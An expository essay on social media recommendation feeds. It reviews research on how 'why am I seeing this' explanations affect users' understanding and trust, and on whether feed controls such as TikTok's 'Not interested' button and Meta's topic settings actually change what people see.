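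*f-RecX* (Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in three explanations shown in recommender systems went unread, and that the best length was around 20 words. The 30 Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2025) also wanted concise, non-technical explanations, mostly when they came across unfamiliar content. Platforms therefore have good reasons to keep explanations short, but a reader's satisfaction with a 20-word explanation is weak evidence that they understood it.

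A feeling of understanding can also change other beliefs. *Explaining how algorithms work reduces consumers' concerns* (Querci, 2022) reports four online experiments in which detailed explanations of AI algorithms made people less worried about data collection. Feeling that they understood the algorithms helped to account for this. Learning that a particular app collects little data may be a good reason to worry less about it, but feeling that one understands its software is not.

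However, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining decision making algorithms through UI*, measured both objective and self-reported understanding and found that comprehension improved when explanations showed the algorithm's inner workings or let people interact with it. The interactive explanations worked better but took more time. Wang's text explanations also produced gains, at least for some people.

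People may be less prone to the illusion about algorithms than about other things. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which people rated their understanding of a decision process lower after having to explain it, whether an algorithm or a human expert made the decision. Their ratings fell more for the human expert. People seem to start out more modest about how well they understand algorithms, which fits surveys in which a large share of social media users say they don't understand them. A short explanation could make people more confident without teaching them much, but experiments on loans and films can't show how often this happens with feeds.

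### Testing whether readers can predict the feed

A better test of a simplified explanation is whether readers can roughly predict what the feed will do after a given action. A user who understands the feed should know whether an angry comment will bring more videos of the same kind, even though no user could say which video will come next, and X's engineers probably couldn't either.

Suppose the platform that ranked videos A and B tests a new panel that reads, "We show you videos similar to the ones you like." A user keeps seeing videos about parking disputes, which start with the same predictions as video B and a score of 1.20. The weights are still 1 for finishing, 5 for liking and 10 for commenting. Before and after reading the panel, she predicts whether each of five actions would bring her more of these videos, fewer or about the same number. In this example, score changes of less than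 0.01 don't affect the feed.

| Action | Change in prediction | Change in score | Correct answer | Her answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking one | Liking: 0.04 to 0.06 | +0.10 | More | More |
| Skipping one at once | Finishing: 0.40 to 0.30 | −0.10 | Fewer | Fewer |
| Writing an angry comment | Commenting: 0.06 to 0.08 | +0.20 | More | Fewer |
| Watching to the end in disgust | Finishing: 0.40 to 0.50 | +0.10 | More | The same |
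| Undoing one old like | Liking: 0.040 to 0.039 | −0.005 | The same | Fewer |

She rates her understanding at 3 out of 7 before reading the panel and 5 afterwards, but gets two answers right both times. The panel may have made her more confident in her wrong answers. It mentions only likes, so undoing a like seems a sensible way to get rid of the videos, and watching one to the end without liking it seems harmless.

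If the panel added, "We also rank videos higher when we expect you to comment", she might correct her answer about the angry comment and score three. That would be a real improvement, although she would still be wrong about watching in disgust. The question about the angry comment is useful because she has to apply the rule to answer it. A question about whether comments affect the ranking would only test whether she remembered the sentence.

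One person's score on five questions means little, since someone who guessed every answer would get at least two right about 54% of the time. The platform would need many readers and more questions. It would also need a group that saw no explanation, because some people can already predict their feeds well from experience. Given what Ostinelli and colleagues found, another group should see a link to the explanation without having to open it. If that group felt just as well informed as the readers but predicted no better than people who saw nothing, the link would be making people more confident without improving their knowledge.

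The correct answer should sometimes be "about the same", as with the old like, so that people can't score well just by assuming that every action matters. Participants should also say how sure they are of each answer. An explanation that makes people less sure of their wrong answers has done some good, even if the number of correct answers stays the same.

On a real feed, the hardest part is finding out the correct answers. A like on TikTok doesn't seem to bring similar videos straight away, so the answer "more" might be wrong for the next few minutes and right for the following week. Each question would therefore have to specify a period. Platforms can find the answers with the group comparisons they already use to test new versions of a feed. Outside researchers could build a small feed with known weights and be certain of the answers, but that feed would be simpler than the one people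 use.

A test like this would also identify explanations that leave people worse off. Someone who believed TikTok's false statements about comments on similar videos could feel better informed than someone who had read nothing but make worse predictions.

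## How explanations change trust

An explanation can make people feel better informed without helping them predict their feeds. It can also make them trust a feed more without giving them a good reason to.

### Trust in a video, an algorithm or a company

Someone who uses TikTok for recipes may expect the next recipe to work and think the algorithm is good at finding recipes, but still doubt that the company is honest about how it uses her data. An explanation can affect each of these judgments separately. "You like similar videos" gives her a reason to try a particular recipe. Learning that the platform ranks videos higher if it predicts they will get comments is more relevant to her opinion of the algorithm. If she finds out that the app's explanation was false, she has reason to doubt the company, even if the recipe is excellent.

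Questionnaires often don't distinguish between trust in a single result and trust in the whole system. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked people using a hiring tool, "How much do you trust the algorithm?" The researchers acknowledge that the answer could refer to the score on the screen or to the tool as a whole.

### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's reliability. A company may welcome any increase in trust, but someone who gets medical advice from an unreliable feed would be better off trusting it less.

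Suppose a platform asks users to rate their trust from 1 to 7, and the average is 4. It then gives half of them accurate reasons for their recommendations and the other half false ones, such as "You commented on similar videos" for people who have never commented. If trust rises to 5 in both groups, the platform can truthfully report that explanations increased trust. But trust rose equally whether or not the explanations were true, so they persuaded people without informing them. If trust had risen to 5 with the accurate reasons and fallen to 3 with the false ones, users would have been judging the platform by the content of its explanations.

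Accurate explanations don't necessarily raise trust. Someone who wants a calm feed might reasonably lower their trust rating from 4 to 3 after reading how comments affect the ranking.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a result similar to the first in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read AI-written answers to searches about topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references made people trust the answers more, and trust rose just as much when the references were broken or invented, even though participants could have clicked the links to check them.

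Another group saw Google's own explanation of how its AI search works, in which the company describes some drawbacks and says that high-quality web results reduce them. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI and so had the least experience to check it against. The explanation resembles a platform's help page, but the comparison is limited because people judge a search answer mainly by whether it is true and a video by whether it is worth watching.

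Explanations can also change what people do without changing how much trust they report. Hunsicker and colleagues had 218 people rate six job applicants, using each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as the applicant's final grade, had affected each score. When a score was wrong, its chart was wrong in the same direction. One chart showed English skills lowering the score of an applicant whose CV described fluent English, so anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have found the mistake.

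Hunsicker and colleagues found that people with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without them, although the researchers had expected the charts to help people notice errors. The charts made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores, or to how much they said they trusted the algorithm. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. But these participants had a CV to check the explanation against, and users of a feed rarely have anything like that.

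### Three explanations of a grade

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested how the amount of detail in an explanation affects trust among students on a large online course. Students submitted an essay, then graded their own and several by other students. An algorithm combined the peer grades for each essay, adjusting for graders who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate. Kizilcec analysed data from 103 of the 120 participants, excluding 17 who had not graded their own essay or had submitted it too late.

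Each student saw their grade with one of three explanations, chosen at random. The 39 students in the low-transparency group read only that their peers had given them this grade, although the algorithm had adjusted it. The 34 in the medium group read that the algorithm corrected for their peers' bias and accuracy, and they were also given the name of the statistical method. The 30 in the high group read the same text and also saw each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

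On the same page, students answered four questions: how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6, and classed students as disappointed if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received.

| Explanation | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the rest |
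|---|---|---|
| Low: one sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium: how the algorithm adjusts grades | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High: the same, plus the individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students given one sentence of explanation, those disappointed with their grade trusted the system much less than the others did. The medium explanation eliminated this difference, but it returned when students were also shown the individual grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra information may have confused students or turned their attention from the fair procedure back to the disappointing grade. The paper recommends transparency that is "not too little and not too much".

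### How much follows from 103 students

The table's six groups average 17 students each, so the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 among disappointed students has a margin of error of about 0.8 and could easily be chance. The fall from 3.72 to 2.77 is a little larger than its margin of error. Kizilcec's own tests compared disappointed students with the rest at each level of detail, but did not test whether one level produced more trust than another. In the experiment's favour, Kizilcec had predicted this pattern from an earlier incident in a university class, where students accepted the news that their marks would be adjusted for harsh graders but became upset when they saw their marks before and after the adjustment.

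Across all 103 students, the level of detail made no significant difference to trust. If disappointed and other students had been equally common in every group, average trust would have been 3.60, 3.71 and 3.33. An explanation designed for everybody would probably have a much smaller effect overall than it had among disappointed students.

The three explanations also probably differ in more than how much information they contain. The medium one presents the algorithm as a remedy for unfair grading, so it is partly reassurance, while the high one supplies evidence. A student who sees grades of 9, 9, 8 and 3 from four peers may reasonably wonder about the 3, and may be right to trust the result less. The experiment did not check whether the final grades were accurate, so it can't show which students' trust was better calibrated. It also can't show whether a longer description of the procedure,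 without the individual grades, would have lowered trust.

Grades also differ from feeds because students on this course expected a particular grade, it counted towards a certificate, and the explanation was right beside it. People scroll past hundreds of videos a day, seldom expect a particular one, and have to open a panel to see why it was recommended. On social media, the nearest equivalent to a disappointed student may be a creator who expected 10,000 views and got 300. Still, people who open a panel have often just seen something that surprised them, so the disappointed students are probably a better guide to them than the other students are.

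Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, ran a similar test with 227 participants on an invented dating site. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the site told single people that it normally generated five "Top Picks", then showed them two, five or ten. In the paper, detailed explanations raised trust when people got fewer or more picks than promised, while short ones worked better when people got the expected five. According to the university's account, however, a simple explanation was enough for people who got ten.

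Both experiments suggest that people care more about an explanation when a result surprises them. But more detail reduced trust among Kizilcec's disappointed students and increased it among people in Sun and colleagues' experiment who got too few matches. Sun and colleagues tested nine versions of the site with only about 25 people per version, so neither experiment can settle how long an explanation should be.

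### Reasons without content

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an older experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, at five pages, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. Psychologists call a reason like this placebic, because it has the form of an explanation but no content.

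Eiband and colleagues tested whether software could produce the same effect. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read how the app used her age, weight and height to calculate calories and nutrients.

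| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Placebic explanations did nearly as well as real ones here, but the groups were tiny and the comparison has other problems. The recommendations were simulated, so even the "real" explanations described calculations that the app never made. One placebic message also promised "the best result" from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the people who chose salad may have believed the promise.

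Later studies have not clearly repeated the effect. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert had 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 use a website that recommended maths exercises. Some read that the site had picked an exercise because its algorithm had calculated it, and they trusted the site no more than pupils who got no reason. Others saw real explanations, which predicted how many attempts they would need and showed how many other pupils had needed. These explanations raised a combined score for qualities such as competence and honesty, but not the answers to a direct question about trust. With 12 or 13 pupils in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

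Plausible explanations that don't reflect how a system works can make people less likely to follow its advice. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had people decide whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers with help from an AI system. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. People tended to go with their own intuition, which they may find easier with a song than with a calorie plan.

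*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) measured both satisfaction and performance as people solved puzzles with help from an AI agent. Those who got explanations they could act on scored higher than those who got placebic explanations, which give no useful information, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found the same pattern. In the puzzle experiment, however, placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the evidence that an empty explanation is better than none remains weak.

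On a feed, "We recommend this because we think you'll like it" would be a placebic explanation, one that gives no real reason. The generic reasons that Mousavi and colleagues found throughout their audit of TikTok, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, contain only slightly more information. If a platform tested these reasons by asking users how satisfied they were, it might never learn that a more useful explanation was possible.

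### Trust and the feeling of understanding

Explanations seem to raise trust largely by making people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of charts that showed how an AI system reached its decisions. Trust rose by 0.255 points on average. Of that rise, 0.239 points went along with a greater feeling of understanding, and the remaining 0.016 was too small to distinguish from zero.

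This does not prove that feeling informed caused the trust, because people who come to trust a system may then start to feel that they understand it. The experiment also measured perceived rather than actual understanding, so someone who confidently misread an explanation would have looked like a success.

Wang also tested real understanding, with more encouraging results. In an exploratory analysis, people who learned more from the explanations also felt they understood more, and people who felt they understood more trusted the recommender more. But trust rose only modestly in the film experiment, and the gains disappeared when illustrations accompanied the text. People who looked at the explanations for longer did not trust the recommender more. In the news experiment, trust rose for some people with greater knowledge of AI and hardly changed for those with less.

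Explanations that help people decide when to trust a system should also help them make better decisions with it. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of many experiments. Among 7,706 participants, those who got an AI system's advice with explanations performed only slightly better than those who got the advice alone. Some explanations may help people reject bad advice while others make them accept it, as in the hiring experiment, and an average would hide both effects.

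### Four platforms' explanations

Most of these experiments used systems that have little in common with a social media feed. Alam and colleagues came closer by showing 120 participants four platforms' explanations in short scenarios. Participants rated how clear and understandable the explanations were, whether they could act on them, how satisfied they were, and how much trust or scepticism they felt.

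Participants with greater algorithm literacy gave more favourable ratings, which is a little surprising because they are more likely to notice what an explanation leaves out. The researchers did not compare the explanations with how the platforms had ranked content, so the study can't show whether the explanations deserved those ratings.

Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, yet many remained sceptical that platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. A person can find an explanation clear and helpful while doubting that the company has told them everything, though the researchers call this a paradox. The doubt is well founded, since short panels leave out most of how a feed ranks posts.

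Alam and colleagues found that algorithm literacy mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation, and they conclude that better design won't be enough unless users know enough about algorithms to interpret explanations. Li and Aral, however, found that references increased trust most among people with less education, even though some of the references were false. The two findings are compatible if people need some knowledge to learn from an explanation but very little to find one reassuring. Neither study tested this directly, and education is only a rough guide to algorithm literacy.

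### When an explanation lowers trust

An honest explanation may reveal how closely a company watches its users. Instagram, for example, tracks how long people spend on each author's posts. If a panel read, "You have spent 47 minutes on your ex-partner's posts since September," the user might agree that the recommendation was a good guess but trust Instagram less for making it. Querci found that detailed explanations have also made people less worried about data collection, so the effect may depend on whether the tracking is more intrusive than people had assumed.

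People may also lose trust when an explanation contradicts their experience. In the TikTok audit, for example, the app wrongly said that an account had posted comments. A person told this about their own account would know it was false and could reasonably doubt TikTok's other explanations.

True explanations can seem wrong as well. Someone whose friend borrowed their phone to search for antibiotics may think "You searched for this" is an obvious mistake. In the hiring experiment, trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 after accurate scores and 2.53 after inaccurate ones, and nearly all of the difference was associated with how unexpected the scores were. Surprise is a useful warning when people's expectations are right, but it can also lead people with mistaken expectations to distrust an accurate system.

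A company's reputation affects how people read its explanations. Someone who already thinks a platform is hiding something may take a short explanation as proof of that and a long one as small print. S. Shyam Sundar, a researcher on the dating experiment, told Penn State that many current explanations are treated like disclaimers, and called this "due diligence rather than being socially responsible". A better-worded explanation may do little to change the mind of a user who shares this view.

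Companies can also lose trust by admitting uncertainty. In another part of their experiment, Li and Aral coloured passages of the search answers to show how confident the AI was. This reduced trust even when the colours marked confident passages as well as uncertain ones. In this experiment, then, a company would have gained more trust by adding invented references than by showing where its system was uncertain.

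### Whether losing trust is a success

One view is that transparency succeeds when people stop trusting a feed more than it deserves. The Facebook users who became angry when FeedVis showed them their friends' missing posts had trusted the site more beforehand partly because they didn't know it was filtering posts. It would be odd to count the loss of that trust as a fault in the explanation.

This view is right about unearned trust, but trust can also fall when it shouldn't. In Li and Aral's experiment, coloured passages lowered trust in answers whose wording had not changed, and Li and Aral did not check whether those answers deserved less trust. Researchers can call a loss of trust a success only if they know that the feed had a fault and that the explanation helped people recognise it.

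Critics of this view can also reply that people who lose trust may become resigned. Many Irish teenagers understood why platforms wanted their attention and still felt powerless. An explanation that confirms their suspicions may make them more cynical about algorithms without changing how they use the platforms. They may even stop reading explanations, including accurate ones, because they expect reading them to make no difference.

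Resignation is more likely when people have no way to act on what they learn. Researchers studying news recommenders have begun to consider this alongside explanations. *More Than Justifications* (2025) examines what readers need to know and why they would turn personalisation off. A questionnaire about trust can give the same result for someone who acts on an explanation and someone who becomes resigned. Suppose two people learn that their feed favours videos they are likely to comment on, and the trust each reports falls from 5 to 3. One stops arguing under videos she dislikes, while the other decides that every app is the same and carries on arguing.

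## Whether feed controls work, and whether users feel in control

Someone who decides that every app is the same assumes that nothing they do will change their feed. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring what some of the apps' controls do. They have also asked people whether they feel in control, and people's answers often don't match the measured effects.

### The controls on offer in late 2026

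Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the feed controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook, the five platforms most popular with teenagers. Moy identified nine common types of control, and the selection varies widely by platform, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026). Moy also wrote that there is "little understanding" of how the platforms label content or how the controls alter feeds. The table lists the main types.

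| Control | Examples | What it changes | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook | Lowers the ranking of similar posts | Which posts count as similar, and for how long |
| Topic settings | TikTok, Instagram, Facebook | Shows more or less of a topic | How the system decides what a post is about |
| Keyword filter | TikTok | Blocks videos that match chosen words | How many videos on the subject avoid those words |
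| Reset | Instagram | Starts the recommendations afresh | What fills the feed while the system relearns |
| Following feed | Instagram | Limits the feed to followed accounts | Very little, if the order is strictly by time |
| Plain-language request | Facebook, Threads | Shows more or less of whatever the user describes | How the system reads the request and how much it counts |

Some of these controls work as rules and others as evidence. A keyword filter removes a matching video however high its score. The system usually treats "Not interested" as evidence, weighing it against everything else it has recorded about the user. In a post about the Facebook version, Meta said that its algorithms already used thousands of signals and that likes and other interactions supply billions of examples. It added that some people like a post and then ask to see less of the same thing, so even explicit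 signals can conflict.

Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022 (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022) and has since renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested". A tap is ambiguous because someone who taps "Not interested" on a video of a dog in a sports car may be tired of dogs, of cars or of the person who posted it. Hutchinson reported that in October 2026 Facebook began asking follow-up questions after a tap, which users can answer in their own words.

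Meta's main new control, Your Algorithm, began on Instagram Reels as a list of topics a person is predicted to like. When all US users got access, Social Media Today reported that people could add or remove topics and tap one to see examples of the videos it covers. The examples are useful because it is hard to tell from a topic's name which videos it includes. A person who removes "fitness" may still see extreme dieting videos if the system files them under "food". In June, Hutchinson (2026) judged in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that Instagram's latest additions still did not meet some of users' biggest requests.

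Since 13 October 2026, people on Facebook have also been able to type requests into Your Algorithm for both the main feed and Reels. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", which would be awkward to express with a menu. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but the system combines the request with its existing signals. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company said in November that a newly added topic gets extra weight for a limited period. A user who asks for gardening videos and then sees a burst of them might reasonably expect it to last.

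Threads is clearer about how long a request lasts. In June 2026 it added a feature called Your Algo to its existing "Dear Algo" posts, and requests there can last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*. TikTok tells users that its topic settings will not remove a subject entirely.

Instagram also offers a less targeted control, a reset that lets people clear their recommendations without unfollowing anyone. The system then starts learning again from what they do, so if they linger on the same videos, much the same feed may come back.

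Chronological feeds avoid prediction altogether, but DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, point out that the most frequent posters dominate them and that people have trouble finding anyone new. A user's choice of feed may also not last. *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, a newsletter article on user control, reports a Dutch ruling that Meta must stop switching people back after they choose a feed without profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer someone's interests.

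Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists controls but says the exact ones vary by region and device. Even a full list would therefore not show which controls a particular person has, and a friend's advice about where to find a setting may not work on someone else's phone.

### A feed with its settings on show

MySky gives users much more control than the large platforms do. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built it for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. Its settings correspond to the three stages of a recommendation feed: finding posts, ranking them and adjusting the result.

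For the first stage, users divide the feed among four sources. One screenshot shows 30% for accounts the user follows, 20% for posts those accounts liked, 25% for authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% for popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. Another slider sets how old posts can be.

In the second stage, the software scores each post on how likely the user is to engage with it and on how constructive it is. Suppose it multiplies each score by the user's setting for it, then adds the results. A furious post scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.7. With both settings at 0.5, the thoughtful post ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the user moves engagement to 0.7 and constructiveness to 0.3, the furious post ranks higher, by 0.69 to 0.56. On TikTok or Instagram, the company makes this choice for everyone.

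MySky's makers report more than 60,000 daily users, which shows some demand for such a feed. But these people sought it out, and we can't tell from the count how many ever use the sliders. Users still depend on the makers' idea of "constructive" and on a model's prediction of what they will engage with. DiResta and Stray accept that users depend on the makers' idea, arguing that no algorithm is free of values.

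### A test of TikTok's "Not interested" button

Kaplan and colleagues measured what "Not interested" does by comparing copies of the same account, which ordinary users cannot do. To make the copies, they ran TikTok's app on simulated Android phones and recorded the data it sent to the company as an account watched some videos and skipped others. They then changed the data to look as if it came from a new account and sent it to TikTok again. TikTok personalised the new account as though it had watched the videos itself.

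To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They then fetched the next 200 videos for every account without reporting any viewing, because even skipping would have influenced the feed. The clones and the original received similar shares of cooking videos, well above the shares on three fresh accounts. This meant the researchers could make identical accounts behave differently and compare the results.

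The main experiment had three phases of 200 videos each.

1. An account searched for a topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. Four clones of that account went through another 200 videos. Two skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then pressed "Not interested".
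3. One account from each pair went back to watching the topic, while the other carried on as before, for 200 more videos.

The researchers ran this experiment 15 times, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. A language model classified each video as on or off topic based on its description, hashtags and other text.

TikTok picked up the interests quickly. During the first phase, cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed and fitness reached 38%. On accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other topics made up 1.5% each.

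Before the main second phase, Kaplan and colleagues tested the two ways of showing disinterest on clones of a cooking account, with two clones for each behaviour.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking videos by nearly half, and pressing the button cut it by 84%. The two accounts that used the button pressed it 19 times in total and ended up with about the same share of cooking videos as accounts with no history of watching them. These two accounts had watched each video before rejecting it, which signals interest, so someone who presses the button straight away might see an even larger drop.

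The button's advantage was less consistent across the 15 full runs. It clearly beat skipping in ten and did about as well in the other five. The third phase tested how long the effect lasted. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when an account that had resumed watching a topic received significantly more of it than its twin, which was still rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
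|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping but in only five after "Not interested". Part of the difference may be that an account can return to a topic only if the feed still offers some of it, and the button left far fewer videos on the topic to watch. The system may therefore have recorded the rejection no more strongly than it recorded skipping.

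A relapse can also be appropriate. An account that starts watching cooking videos again looks exactly like a person who has started to enjoy them again, and most people would want the feed to respond. The same response would harm someone who had been trying to avoid betting. The audit shows that later viewing can override the button, but it does not establish when it should.

The simulated users were also more consistent than real people, who like, share, follow and get distracted. Each one responded to a single topic, rejected it at every chance and never developed a new interest to replace it. With only five runs per topic, the difference between betting and cooking could partly be chance, and TikTok could have changed the button since. The study is still the best evidence that "Not interested" has an effect on TikTok, and that the effect is usually larger than that of scrolling past.

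The button is hard to find. Users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video, and few people would look under "Share" for a way to reject a video.

### YouTube in 2022

An earlier investigation of YouTube suggested the opposite. In 2022 Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, asked people what they did to control their recommendations, whether they thought the recommendations changed, and whether they felt in control. One chapter of the report is called "Nothing changed", and the title of another begins "Meager and inadequate".

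The two studies concern different platforms several years apart, and weaker controls on YouTube may explain why these titles seem at odds with an 84% drop. Mozilla also asked users, who judge a button by whether it does what they hoped. Kaplan and colleagues make this point about their own results, noting that a statistically significant change can still disappoint users. They cite TikTok users who reported that "Not interested" failed to stop videos they found harmful.

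### Why a working button can seem useless

TikTok users in the study by Masood and colleagues saw an average of 332 videos a day. If the cooking figures applied to a feed of that size, about 101 of those videos (30.5%) would be about cooking before the user pressed the button, and about 16 afterward. That drop would please someone who wanted fewer cooking videos, but someone recovering from an eating disorder who wanted none would still see one roughly every 20 videos and could easily conclude that the button was broken.

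Smaller changes are harder to notice. A topic that makes up 1.5% of the feed would appear about five times a day. If the button halved that, the average would fall to 2.5, but the user would still see five or more of the videos on about one day in nine, even if each video were an independent draw. Real feeds vary more than this. A person who saw five of the videos the day after pressing the button would have little reason to think it had worked.

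People also disagree about what the button is for. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes research on Instagram's "Not Interested" button in which users had different expectations about which people and posts their feedback would affect, and struggled to connect later changes in the feed with anything they had done. A user who expects the button to remove an account from the feed will think it failed if it only reduces a topic, and the platform may never learn that the user expected something else.

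### Why a useless button can seem to work

People can also feel more in control of a feed when its controls don't work. Dong and colleagues summarise an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, who compared working feed controls with placebo controls that acted at random. Both kinds increased people's sense of control.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a control that does nothing can seem to work by chance. A slider labelled "more cycling" might only replace the 20 posts on the screen with 20 others. If one post in ten on the platform is about cycling, the new screen will contain more cycling posts than the old one 39% of the time, the same number 21% of the time, and fewer 39% of the time. A user who tries the slider three times has a 77% chance of seeing it "work" at least once. People who expect a slider to work may remember only the times it seemed to.

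A later replication found a smaller effect on satisfaction, and the strength of such placebo effects varies with the design and the user. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many people on TikTok or Facebook are content with controls that do little. But it does show that asking people whether they feel in control can't establish that a control works. A company could make this mistake honestly, because satisfaction surveys might not reveal that a slider lost most of its influence when engineers retrained the ranking model.

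Some controls give people better reasons to feel in charge. In one of two studies that Dong and colleagues describe, YouTube's autoplay and recommendations weakened people's sense of agency, while search and playlists supported it. In the other, an experiment with a modified version of Twitter called Chirp, people felt more in control when they had filters and a notice that they had seen all the new posts, but not when they had a dashboard of time spent. The time people spent on Chirp stayed the same. A company that judged the filters only by screen time would have considered them a failure, but people may have wanted a say in what they saw rather than to see less of it.

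Feeling in control can benefit users. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) links a low sense of agency over technology to lost sleep, lost productivity and dissatisfaction with social media. But people who feel in control because of a setting that has no effect have less reason to complain, try another setting or leave the app. If they are trying to avoid something harmful, they would be better off knowing that the setting had failed.

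### Nineteen people and a more open TikTok

One way to match users' sense of control to what the controls actually do is to show them what each adjustment did. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a TikTok-like "provotype", a prototype meant to provoke discussion, and interviewed 19 people as they tried it.

In the settings, participants could change how much the feed relied on five kinds of data: demographics, searches, interactions such as clicks and viewing time, stated interests, and the activity of friends and similar users. They could also set it to favour recent behaviour over older. On the feed, a coloured icon on each video showed which kind of data had contributed most, such as blue for demographics or green for interactions. Someone who turned up interactions should have seen more green icons. A "data diary" listed recent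 actions, such as searches and skips, alongside the changes they had caused. Other features let people look for more varied videos or switch between modes for different situations.

Participants said the features helped them understand how their actions affected their recommendations, and they wanted active influence over personalisation. This combination makes sense because an explanation helps people work out which setting to change, and a visible result lets them see whether the change worked. Most "Why am I seeing this?" panels offer some form of explanation but don't show people the results of their changes.

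However, the mock-up was a set of clickable screens made in the design program Figma, with no recommendation system behind them. The study could explore what people wanted and how the features made them feel, but not measure effective control. Its 19 interviews also can't show how many people would use the sliders after the first week.

It would also be difficult to make the icons accurate. When a neural network makes the predictions, there may be no clear way to work out how much "searches" and "interactions" each contributed. If a platform calculated the colours badly, users would turn up a slider, see more green and feel in control, even though the feed had hardly changed. This would be a more convincing placebo than the random slider, because users would seem to see its effect in the feed itself.

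### How teenagers read their settings

Teenagers often assume that a setting protects them because it exists. Dong and colleagues asked 11 people aged 14 to 17 to think aloud as they completed six tasks on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The tasks covered notifications, screen time, account privacy, reporting, access to personal data and deleting an account.

The teenagers judged each setting by their own routines and past experience, and often left dense or unclear settings alone. Many could see that a protection was weak or confusing, yet still relied on the platform to decide what protection should look like. Some saw extra steps as evidence that a process was safe or responsible, so they are unlikely to object when it is tedious. Designers normally regard extra steps as an obstacle, and earlier research had found that platforms use them to discourage people from deleting accounts.

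Eleven people are too few to show how common these reactions are, and none of the six tasks involved the recommendation feed. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Colin Gray, has done paid work as an expert witness in cases about social media. The findings still suggest caution about feed controls. If teenagers assume that a privacy setting works because the platform provides it, they may assume the same of a topic slider, whose effects are harder to check.

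Most teenagers don't use safety tools such as screen-time limits, break reminders and parental controls. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) cites internal company figures showing that often fewer than 2% of minors on Meta's platforms and TikTok used such tools. The figures, which became public through lawsuits in the United States, don't show whether teenagers disliked the tools, couldn't find them or had never heard of them.

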